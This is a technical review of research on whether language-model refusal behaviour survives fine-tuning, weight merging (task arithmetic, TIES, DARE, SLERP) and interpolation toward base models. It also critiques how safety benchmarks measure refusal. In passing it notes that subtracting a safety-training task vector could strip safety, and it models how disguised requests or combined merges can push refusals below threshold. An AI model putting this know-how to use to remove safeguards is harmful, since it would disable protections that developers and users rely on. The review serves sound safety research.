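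Ponkshe and colleagues accept that one direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and that a developer can edit it without affecting anything else. Their experiments give good evidence against that claim for the main directions of the alignment update, but don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that safety is not linearly separable at all.

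### Methods that assume a safety subspace

Several methods built on a low-rank safety subspace nevertheless report clear gains. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, looked for the subspace in a different place. They ran 128 harmful requests with refusals through an aligned model and took the strongest patterns in each layer's output. They then trained the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reversed the sign of the weight change to get a safety update. They projected this update onto the patterns and added the result to models that had lost their safety in fine-tuning.

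In one test, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned to classify news articles refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. Adding the projected safety update raised this to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. Adding the whole safety update, as the earlier method RESTA does, gave 51% refusals and 69% accuracy.

A second test started with safety training on jailbreak examples, which cut the same Llama model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 82% to 35%. When Zhou and colleagues added only the projected part of the update from this training to the original model, refusals on AdvBench still rose from 87% to 98%, and IFEval stayed at 82%.

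The experiments show that one can add a safety update along these patterns without much damage. That is a narrower claim than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the safety subspace is isolated from the model's general capabilities. Learning mathematics might use the same patterns, which the experiments don't test. Zhou and colleagues chose the patterns using only harmful requests, with no harmless ones for contrast, so many are probably patterns that the model needs for any text. The comparisons also lack a random projection of the same rank. The nearest substitute is DARE, which drops random entries of the update instead of random directions. It left IFEval at 46%, so the choice of patterns probably matters.

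*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILS, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. SAILS uses the directions corresponding to the features it finds as the starting point for a LoRA adapter. After safety training with SAILS, Gemma 2 9B gave safe answers to 99.6% of test prompts, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA and 98.2% for Google's instruction-tuned version.

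In a further test on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary LoRA reached 87.6% safe answers, and starting in the safety subspace raised this to 96.8%. Adding a penalty for leaving the subspace lowered the figure to 95.2%. Without the penalty, training turned the adapters 41 to 54 degrees away from where they began, depending on the model. The subspace was a good place to start, but the best adapters didn't stay in it. The test did not include an adapter that started from random directions of the same size, so part of the gain may be unrelated to safety features.

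The safety rate also counts some confused replies as safe. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one SAILS model replied with "Who is your favorite superhero?" and some broken sentences. Wang and colleagues classify this reply as deflecting the topic.

The best case for a separate safety subspace comes from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested extra refusal training on already aligned models. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, training all the weights cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40% to almost zero, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71% to 60%. Training only a LoRA adapter cut the jailbreak rate to 8% and left mathematics at 70%. Mou and colleagues explain the difference by how similar each update's directions were to the strongest directions of the original weights. The similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and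 above 0.4 for full training. Adapters for finance and programming had a higher similarity than the safety adapter and did more damage.

This shows that extra safety training can do little harm to a model's other abilities, at least when the model can already refuse harmful requests. The explanation is less convincing because, by default, Mou and colleagues compared only the eight strongest directions of each matrix. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so most directions are nearly perpendicular to those eight, including many that a mathematics update could use.

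### Protecting responses instead of directions

Other defences project updates according to the inputs they affect. Let the columns of $X$ be the vectors that enter a matrix $W$ when the model reads harmful prompts. If a projection $\Pi$ sends all of them to zero, then

$$(W + \Delta\,\Pi)\,X = W X$$

and the update cannot change what the matrix does on those prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence of this kind. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports what happens without the projection. The share of harmful answers after fine-tuning rose from 3.6% to 52%, while accuracy on the new task hardly changed, from 28.0% to 28.6%.

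That is much more selective than anything Ponkshe and colleagues achieved, but the two results are compatible. Their method filtered updates by the output patterns that alignment had changed most, whereas this defence holds the model's response to certain inputs fixed, which can work even if the weights involved are also used for other tasks. The guarantee covers only the prompts in $X$, and protection for other harmful requests depends on how closely they resemble those prompts.

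Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety and general learning are entangled in the ordinary weights. They try to reduce the entanglement by rewriting each weight matrix in terms of the input patterns that harmful prompts produce, then freezing the new coefficients that matter most for refusal. In a Llama 2 7B that had received separate safety training, average attack success after fine-tuning was 54% with nothing frozen, 34% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, and 15% with 10% of the new coefficients frozen.

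The change of coordinates helped much less in Meta's own Llama 2 7B Chat. There, freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates already cut attack success from 21% to 9%. Freezing them in the new coordinates cut it to 7%, with slightly lower accuracy in mathematics. So how entangled safety looks may depend on how the model learned it, as well as on the coordinates.

### Why a small necessary part can be hard to separate

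A part of the model can be necessary for refusal without being used only for refusal, so the success of disabling experiments is consistent with the finding that safety has no subspace of its own. Suppose refusal depends entirely on the direction $(1, 0)$, and learning mathematics requires a change along $(1, 1)$. A disabling experiment that erased $(1, 0)$ would remove all refusals, showing that this single direction controls safety. But a filter that blocked all movement along $(1, 0)$ to protect refusal would also remove half the energy of the mathematics update.

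Fine-tuning can also break refusal without changing the weights that refusal depends on, as it did when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety. *Safety Anchor* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, arguing that harmful updates spread across so much of the weight space that an attacker can always find one perpendicular to any low-rank set of blocked directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), by contrast, reports that updates for restoring refusal lie in a subspace so narrow that a single refusal example gives almost the same direction as a whole batch. Both can be true, because there may be one easy way to restore refusal and many ways to break it.

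Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal if safety is sensitive to only a few directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of a billion weights, a random update would put about a millionth of its energy into them. Their answer is that training follows a curved path. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by about

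$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

The first term can avoid the sensitive directions completely while the second points into them. Movement into those directions then grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16.

The experiments support only part of this theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the sensitive directions in two small models and measured how far finished updates extended into them. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was larger for most, but not all, of the datasets that made the models more harmful, and with LoRA there was no clear relationship. They did not measure the curvature itself, and because they examined only finished updates, they could not tell whether the overlap was there from the start or developed during training. If the theory is right, a filter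 computed before training will become outdated as the weights change, and developers will have to keep recomputing it.

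## How weights are averaged and added, and why it can work

RESTA and LSSF add a safety update to a fine-tuned model, which is one case of a more general technique. Given the weights of several related models, anyone can average them, or add the difference between two models' weights to a third, without any training. Several theories explain why this often works well, but they mostly concern average performance on a task, and a model can do well on average while failing to refuse harmful requests.

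### Averaging and spherical interpolation

Linear averaging mixes two models weight by weight:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the mean of the two parents' weights. If $\theta_1$ is a base model and $\theta_2$ its post-trained version, the formula becomes $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta$, and $\alpha$ is the interpolation coefficient $\lambda$.

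Averaging two vectors of equal length gives a shorter vector unless they point the same way. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, have an average of length 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) corrects this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2$$

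Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two vectors. For the perpendicular pair, both coefficients are 0.71 at the halfway point, and the result has length 1. SLERP combines only two models at a time, and people usually apply it to each layer separately. Song and Zheng report that SLERP preserves abilities better than averaging when the models were fine-tuned on very different tasks.

For closely related models, however, the correction is tiny. Altaf found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between a model and its true parent. At 0.99, SLERP's halfway coefficients are 0.501 instead of the plain average's 0.5, so applying it to the full weights gives almost exactly the plain average. The two methods would differ substantially if applied to the weight differences, which are often nearly perpendicular.

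### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed combining the weight differences themselves, which they called task vectors. If $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ are the task vectors of $K$ models fine-tuned from the same starting model $\theta_0$, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \tau_i$$

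They chose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data. Setting it to $1/K$ gives the plain average of the $K$ models. Averaging one aligned model with three others from the same base therefore keeps only a quarter of the aligned model's weight difference, unless the others contain similar changes.

Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left both figures unchanged. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was less effective, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic. LSSF likewise reverses a weight change learned from harmful examples.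 An attacker could also try to remove safety behaviour by subtracting the weight change that safety training produced.

Task vectors can also form analogies. To build a classifier of opinions in Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, the researchers started with a task vector for classifying Amazon reviews. They added a vector from training on plain Yelp text and subtracted one from plain Amazon text:

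$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, opinions}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

With the language model T5-base, this scored 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon classifier and 93.4% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding the task vectors of two image classifiers produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy. The best model made by adding the vectors of all eight classifiers kept 91.2%.

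### TIES and DARE

Task vectors can conflict. If one model raised a weight and another lowered it, adding the two changes partly cancels both. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
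2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and elect the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero changes with the elected sign, then multiply the result by $\lambda$ and add it to the starting model.

The plain average of the task vectors $(0.4, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$ is $(0.25, 0.10)$. TIES without trimming gives the same first entry, because both changes are positive. The second entries sum to $+0.2$, so TIES picks the positive sign, ignores the $-0.1$, and keeps the full $0.3$. The result is $(0.25, 0.30)$.

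The vote depends on the size of the changes, not on how many models agree. Merging can therefore discard a small safety update wherever a heavily trained model changed the same weight in the opposite direction. In the example, the other model's larger change replaces the first model's $-0.1$, even if the first model's refusals depended on it.

TIES usually merges models better than simpler methods. On a set of language tasks, separately fine-tuned T5-large models had a mean score of 88.8%. Merging them by plain averaging scored 59.6%, by task arithmetic 73.3%, and by TIES 76.9%. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, however, task arithmetic beat TIES on the smaller T5-base, 73.2% to 69.7%.

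DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced, discards entries at random. It sets each entry $\delta$ of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$. The expected value of each entry stays the same:

$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta$$

With $p = 0.9$, a change of 0.002 becomes either 0 or 0.02, and on average it is still 0.002. People then combine the thinned vectors with any other merging method.

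| Method | Combined change from $(0.4, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$ |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $(0.25, 0.10)$ |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | $(0.50, 0.20)$ |
| TIES without trimming, $\lambda = 1$ | $(0.25, 0.30)$ |
| TIES, keeping the larger entry of each vector, $\lambda = 1$ | $(0.40, 0.30)$ |
| DARE, then plain average | $(0.25, 0.10)$ in expectation, but different in each random draw |

Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the weight changes from SFT, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in instruction following, mathematics or coding. They could drop more from larger models. The method failed after continued pretraining, which had changed weights by around 0.03, compared with at most about 0.002 for typical SFT.

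Dropping weight changes at random and rescaling the rest can work because each output of a matrix sums thousands of small contributions, so the random errors largely cancel. An unchanged expected value would not be enough on its own, because a single random draw could still be far from the average. If 4,096 equal contributions all push an output the same way, dropping 90% of them at random and rescaling the rest gives an error of about 5% of the total change. Dropping 99% gives about 16%. The relative error is larger when the contributions partly cancel one another. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the dropping itself need not be random, and that what matters is randomness in the product of each weight change and the gradient (how strongly the loss responds to that weight).

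### Why the average of two networks can work

A network's output is not a simple function of its weights, so the average of two good networks could easily be useless. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then tested models along the straight line between their weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two endpoints. They called two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier was close to zero, in practice below 2 percentage points.

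When the copies separated at the start of training, models interpolated between them did no better than random guessing in all but the smallest network. Sharing the first 3% of training in one network, or the first 20% in a larger one, almost removed the error barrier between the copies and kept them in one connected region of low error.

Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of pretraining. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP 72 times with different settings and averaged the models' weights. The best single model scored 80.4% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, while the average of all 72 scored 80.0%. They also built a "greedy soup", adding a model to the average only if it did not lower accuracy on held-out images. This soup used five models and scored 81.0%, and it beat the best single model by about 3 points on images unlike the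 training set. However, they found barriers between some models, mainly those trained with high learning rates.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned for the same task. The classifiers formed clusters, with low loss between members of a cluster and barriers between clusters. The clusters generalized differently on specially designed test sentences. Sharing a base model therefore makes a connection likely but does not guarantee it. Song and Zheng list how broad the shared region is in large language models as an open theoretical question.

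They also give a bound on the cost of averaging. If $\beta$ is the greatest curvature of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{\beta}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Fine-tuned models are close together, which makes the last term smaller. But $\beta$ is the curvature in the worst direction, so the bound can still be too loose to be useful.

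Different tasks can also have very different curvatures. Suppose two tasks depend on a single weight $w$. Task A has loss $50w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Averaging the two best values gives $w = 0.5$, where the loss is 12.5 on A and 0.125 on B. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) derives an average that weights each model by its task's curvature. Here that gives $w \approx 0.01$, where the loss is about 0.005 on A and 0.49 on B. The paper's practical version of this method improved both average and worst-task accuracy when merging CLIP models for eight image tasks. To protect refusal this way, a developer would have to measure curvature on harmful prompts, because curvature measured only on the specialist tasks doesn't show how easily refusal breaks.

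### When the effects of weight changes add up

For a small enough weight change, a straight-line approximation describes the effect on the output $f$ for an input $x$:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \tau^{\top}\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much the output changes for a small increase in each weight. If the approximation holds for the combined change too, the effects of two task vectors simply add up:

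$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \tau_1^{\top}\nabla f(x;\theta_0) + \tau_2^{\top}\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, connects this with training by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. If each model takes one step of gradient descent on its own task, using all of that task's data, its task vector is the negative gradient of the task's loss times the learning rate $\eta$. The sum of these vectors is exactly the step that gradient descent would take on all the tasks together.

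From the second step on, the two procedures differ. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the tasks' starting gradients, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After two steps, the weights from joint training differ from the merged weights by about

$$\eta^2\,(H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1)$$

If task 1 is refusing harmful requests, $H_1 g_2$ is the correction that joint training makes once training on task 2 has affected refusal. Merging leaves this correction out.

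*Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) cites an earlier bound on the total distance between merged and jointly trained weights. For $s$ tasks, the bound is $s(\lambda s+1)C$, where $C$ grows with the number of training steps and the sizes of the gradients and curvatures. With $\lambda = 1$ and $C$ fixed, going from two tasks to eight makes the worst-case distance 12 times larger. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) bounds the merged model's excess error. It allows the parent models different numbers of training steps but assumes that all were trained with stochastic gradient descent.

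The straight-line approximation does not fully explain why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, replaced CLIP models with their straight-line approximations and added the same eight task vectors. In the smallest model, average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network. They concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, weight disentanglement. If $D_t$ is the set of inputs for task $t$, a model has this property when

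$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_i \alpha_i\tau_i\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

Each task vector then changes the model's behaviour only on its own inputs, although the change need not be linear. CLIP came close to this for small coefficients, but coefficients above 1 produced more interference. The property seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy and the merged model only 5.5%, about the level of random guessing.

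Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, work out what the property requires when the straight-line approximation holds. Task vector $\tau_j$ leaves task $t$ alone if

$$\tau_j^{\top}\nabla f(x;\theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_t$$

They prove that this holds if the tasks use separate internal features, and explain that it generally fails when the tasks share features. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses addition and analogies in transformers without using the straight-line approximation.

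The condition requires more than perpendicular task vectors. Suppose $\tau_1 = (1,0)$, $\tau_2 = (0,1)$, and the gradient for some input of task 1 is $(1,1)$. The vectors are perpendicular, yet adding $\tau_2$ changes the output for that input by 1. So low cosine similarity between a safety vector and a mathematics vector does not show that adding the mathematics vector leaves refusal unchanged.

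### Where the argument fails for refusal

Weight disentanglement assumes that each input belongs to only one task, but many harmful requests belong to two. A request for working malware is both a coding request and a request an aligned model should refuse. The coding vector should change answers to coding requests, so disentanglement does not determine whether the merged model writes the malware or refuses. Refusal and useful skills also seem to share parts of the model. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

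Low average loss also does little to ensure that refusals survive merging, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. Suppose they make up one prompt in 10,000, and merging lowers the probability of the correct refusal from 99% to 0.7%. The loss on those prompts, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, rises by about 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Failing on every harmful request would raise the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, far below the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues allowed. A test set with no harmful requests would show no change.

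Low loss along a path also does not show that the models on it work the same way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found simple curved paths of low loss between networks that relied on different features of their inputs. Straight paths are better evidence of similarity, but only for the kind of data used to measure the loss.

A small change in the model can also have a large effect on refusal. Suppose a model decides between refusing and complying by comparing two scores, and call the refusal score minus the compliance score the margin. For one harmful request, the margin is −4 in the base model and +2 in the aligned model. If it changes in a straight line, then at interpolation coefficient $\lambda$ it is

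$$-4 + 6\lambda$$

The margin passes zero at $\lambda = 0.67$. If the model always picks the higher score, it complies at $\lambda = 0.6$ and refuses at $\lambda = 0.7$, even though the margin changes by only 0.6 between them. A disguised version of the request might have a margin of only +0.5 in the aligned model, and the merged model would then need a coefficient of at least 0.89 to refuse it. A merged model could therefore comply with the disguised request while still refusing the plain one. Because the margins for different requests cross zero at different coefficients, the refusal rate over many requests can fall gradually even if each answer switches suddenly.

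A threshold can also hide damage. If merging in one specialist lowers a margin from 2 to 0.5, the refusal rate doesn't change, but a second merge that lowers the margin by another 1.5 removes the refusal.

Finally, two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A more exact approximation of the margin $m$, with gradient $g$ and curvature matrix $H$ at the starting weights, is

$$m(\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) \approx m(\theta_0) + g^{\top}(\tau_1+\tau_2) + \tfrac12\tau_1^{\top}H\tau_1 + \tfrac12\tau_2^{\top}H\tau_2 + \tau_1^{\top}H\tau_2$$

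The last term appears only when both changes are present, so no test of either parent can reveal it. For example, if the margin is $1 - 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are changes to two weights, a model with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ has a margin of 1 and refuses, as does one with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Adding both changes gives a margin of −1, and the merged model complies. Averaging the two models sets both changes to 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.5, and the merged model still refuses. In this case, adding changes at full strength is therefore riskier than averaging.

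Some experiments on real models fit this picture. In Zong and colleagues' Llama transplants, the eight MLP blocks produced hardly any refusals when transplanted one at a time but many when transplanted together. A threshold could explain that result without any interaction between blocks. If the margin starts at −6 and each block adds 1, no single block produces a refusal, but all eight together do. Zhou provides better evidence of interaction, having measured margins directly and found that late layers lose much of their effect when they follow the base model's early layers. The size of such interactions for refusal is unknown, so testing the parent models can't replace testing the merged model on harmful requests, including disguised ones.

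## Moving an aligned model part of the way back to its base

A model at interpolation coefficient $\lambda$ has the weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 undoes post-training by the same proportion in every matrix, whereas a layer swap undoes it completely in some layers and not at all in others. Researchers adopted interpolation mainly to recover abilities that post-training had damaged, so they have measured skills at intermediate values of $\lambda$ much more often than refusals.

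### Averaging to reduce the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of ability that can accompany alignment training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied it in OpenLLaMA 3B, which was fine-tuned on chat transcripts and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the main version of RLHF, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model was trained on those picks. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

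Several methods can reduce the skill a model loses during RLHF, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a LoRA adapter, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. When these methods were compared, all of them gave up some reward to preserve skill, but averaging had a better tradeoff than nearly all the others. Averaging also beat mixing pretraining text into RLHF on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

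The effect depended on which layers were averaged. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the skills improved. They suggest that early layers compute features many tasks share, such as representations of words, so two versions of those layers can complement each other. They then chose a separate averaging ratio for each third. In Zephyr 7B β, a DPO-trained model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9.

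The paper recommends an averaging ratio of 0.2. Under its formula, the resulting model keeps only a fifth of the RLHF change, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that alignment does not suffer. The 0.2 may instead be the share of the earlier model.

This work is limited as evidence about safety in two ways. Its starting model could already follow instructions, so the path covers only the RLHF stage and never approaches a base model. It also measured alignment with a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a merged model could refuse fewer harmful requests and still keep its score by giving more helpful answers.

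### Accuracy and calibration between base and aligned models

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base and aligned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, mostly with SLERP. They varied $\lambda$, the fraction of the way from base to aligned, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy.

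A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

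Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The model is 15 points overconfident on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

The ECE of Gemma 3 12B rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.53 in the aligned model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question. The aligned model answered 40% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%. The table shows how accuracy and calibration changed along the path, as well as performance on instruction following (IFEval) and the hardest problems from MATH, a mathematics test.

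| Model | $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
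| | 1 (aligned) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 (base) | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.148 | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.277 | 56.8% | 35.8% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
| | 1 (aligned) | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

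Some intermediate models were more accurate than both parents. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B did best at $\lambda = 0.4$ and the 27B model at 0.5. Both beat their aligned parents by more than 4 points and their base parents, which scored higher than the aligned ones, by 1.9 and 2.5 points respectively. With about 12,000 questions, the sampling error of a score is around half a point, so these gains are probably real. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default for large models, but the best value for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.7, and no SLERP merge of Llama 3.1 8B beat the aligned model on this test.

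Calibration had no such intermediate optimum; in the Gemma models, calibration error grew almost in proportion to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 12B model's error was half that of the aligned model but still 11 times that of the base model. Interpolation removed some of the overconfidence that post-training had added and made the models' open-ended answers more varied. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, lowers a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it cannot improve accuracy as interpolation sometimes did.

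Hu and colleagues call these merges Pareto-superior, meaning better on one measure without being worse on the other. This is true of accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but the halfway models were much worse at following instructions than their aligned parents. Gemma 3 12B fell from 77% to 48% on IFEval. A merge chosen for its MMLU-Pro score may therefore have lost much of its assistant behavior, and that score would not show whether the model had also become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

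### The jump between 0.9 and 1

Much of the change in these models happens in the last tenth of the path. In Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose by only 0.005 between $\lambda = 0$ and 0.9, then by 0.127 between 0.9 and 1. IFEval rose by 31 points over the first nine tenths and 34 over the last. Taken at face value, these figures mean that removing a tenth of the weight difference undoes at least half of post-training's effect.

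In Gemma 3 12B, the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.035 as the merge coefficient went from 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1 (the aligned model), and by 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. The weights alone could cause this uneven rise, but a difference in how the researchers tested the merges and the aligned models could too.

Some Qwen results also suggest a problem with the testing. Linear averaging and SLERP give almost the same weights for closely related parents, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ the two Qwen2.5 7B merges scored within a point of each other on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro and MATH. But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the SLERP merge scored 53% and the linear merge 33%, a larger gap than two nearly identical models should show. One possible cause is the chat template. Merging software has to take the files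 that define it from one parent or the other, and a model that receives prompts in the wrong format can behave much less like an assistant.

This problem is less likely to affect the accuracy gains over the base models, because the scores change smoothly near the base end of the path. Comparisons with the aligned models, including the main safety result, are more doubtful.

### Why ToxiGen and WMDP do not measure refusal

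Hu and colleagues tested the safety of two of their model pairs with ToxiGen, where higher scores are better, and WMDP, where lower scores mean less hazardous knowledge.

| $\lambda$ | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
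| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The ToxiGen scores fall towards the base level as $\lambda$ decreases, while the WMDP scores stay within a few points. Most of the ToxiGen fall comes in the first step away from the aligned model, where Gemma loses 28 of its 43 points and Qwen loses its whole advantage over the base. The other measures also jump at this step, so a difference in testing could account for part of the fall.

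ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, made for research on detecting hate speech. The standard ToxiGen task in the LM Evaluation Harness, the testing software Hu and colleagues used, asks the model whether a statement is hateful and scores the answer. Hu and colleagues describe their score as a measure of toxic generation, but a model's ability to recognize hate speech doesn't determine whether it will write it on request. The scores also depend on whether the model understands the question. Gemma's score was exactly 43.2 at the first four points on the path, which would happen if the models gave the same answer to every statement.

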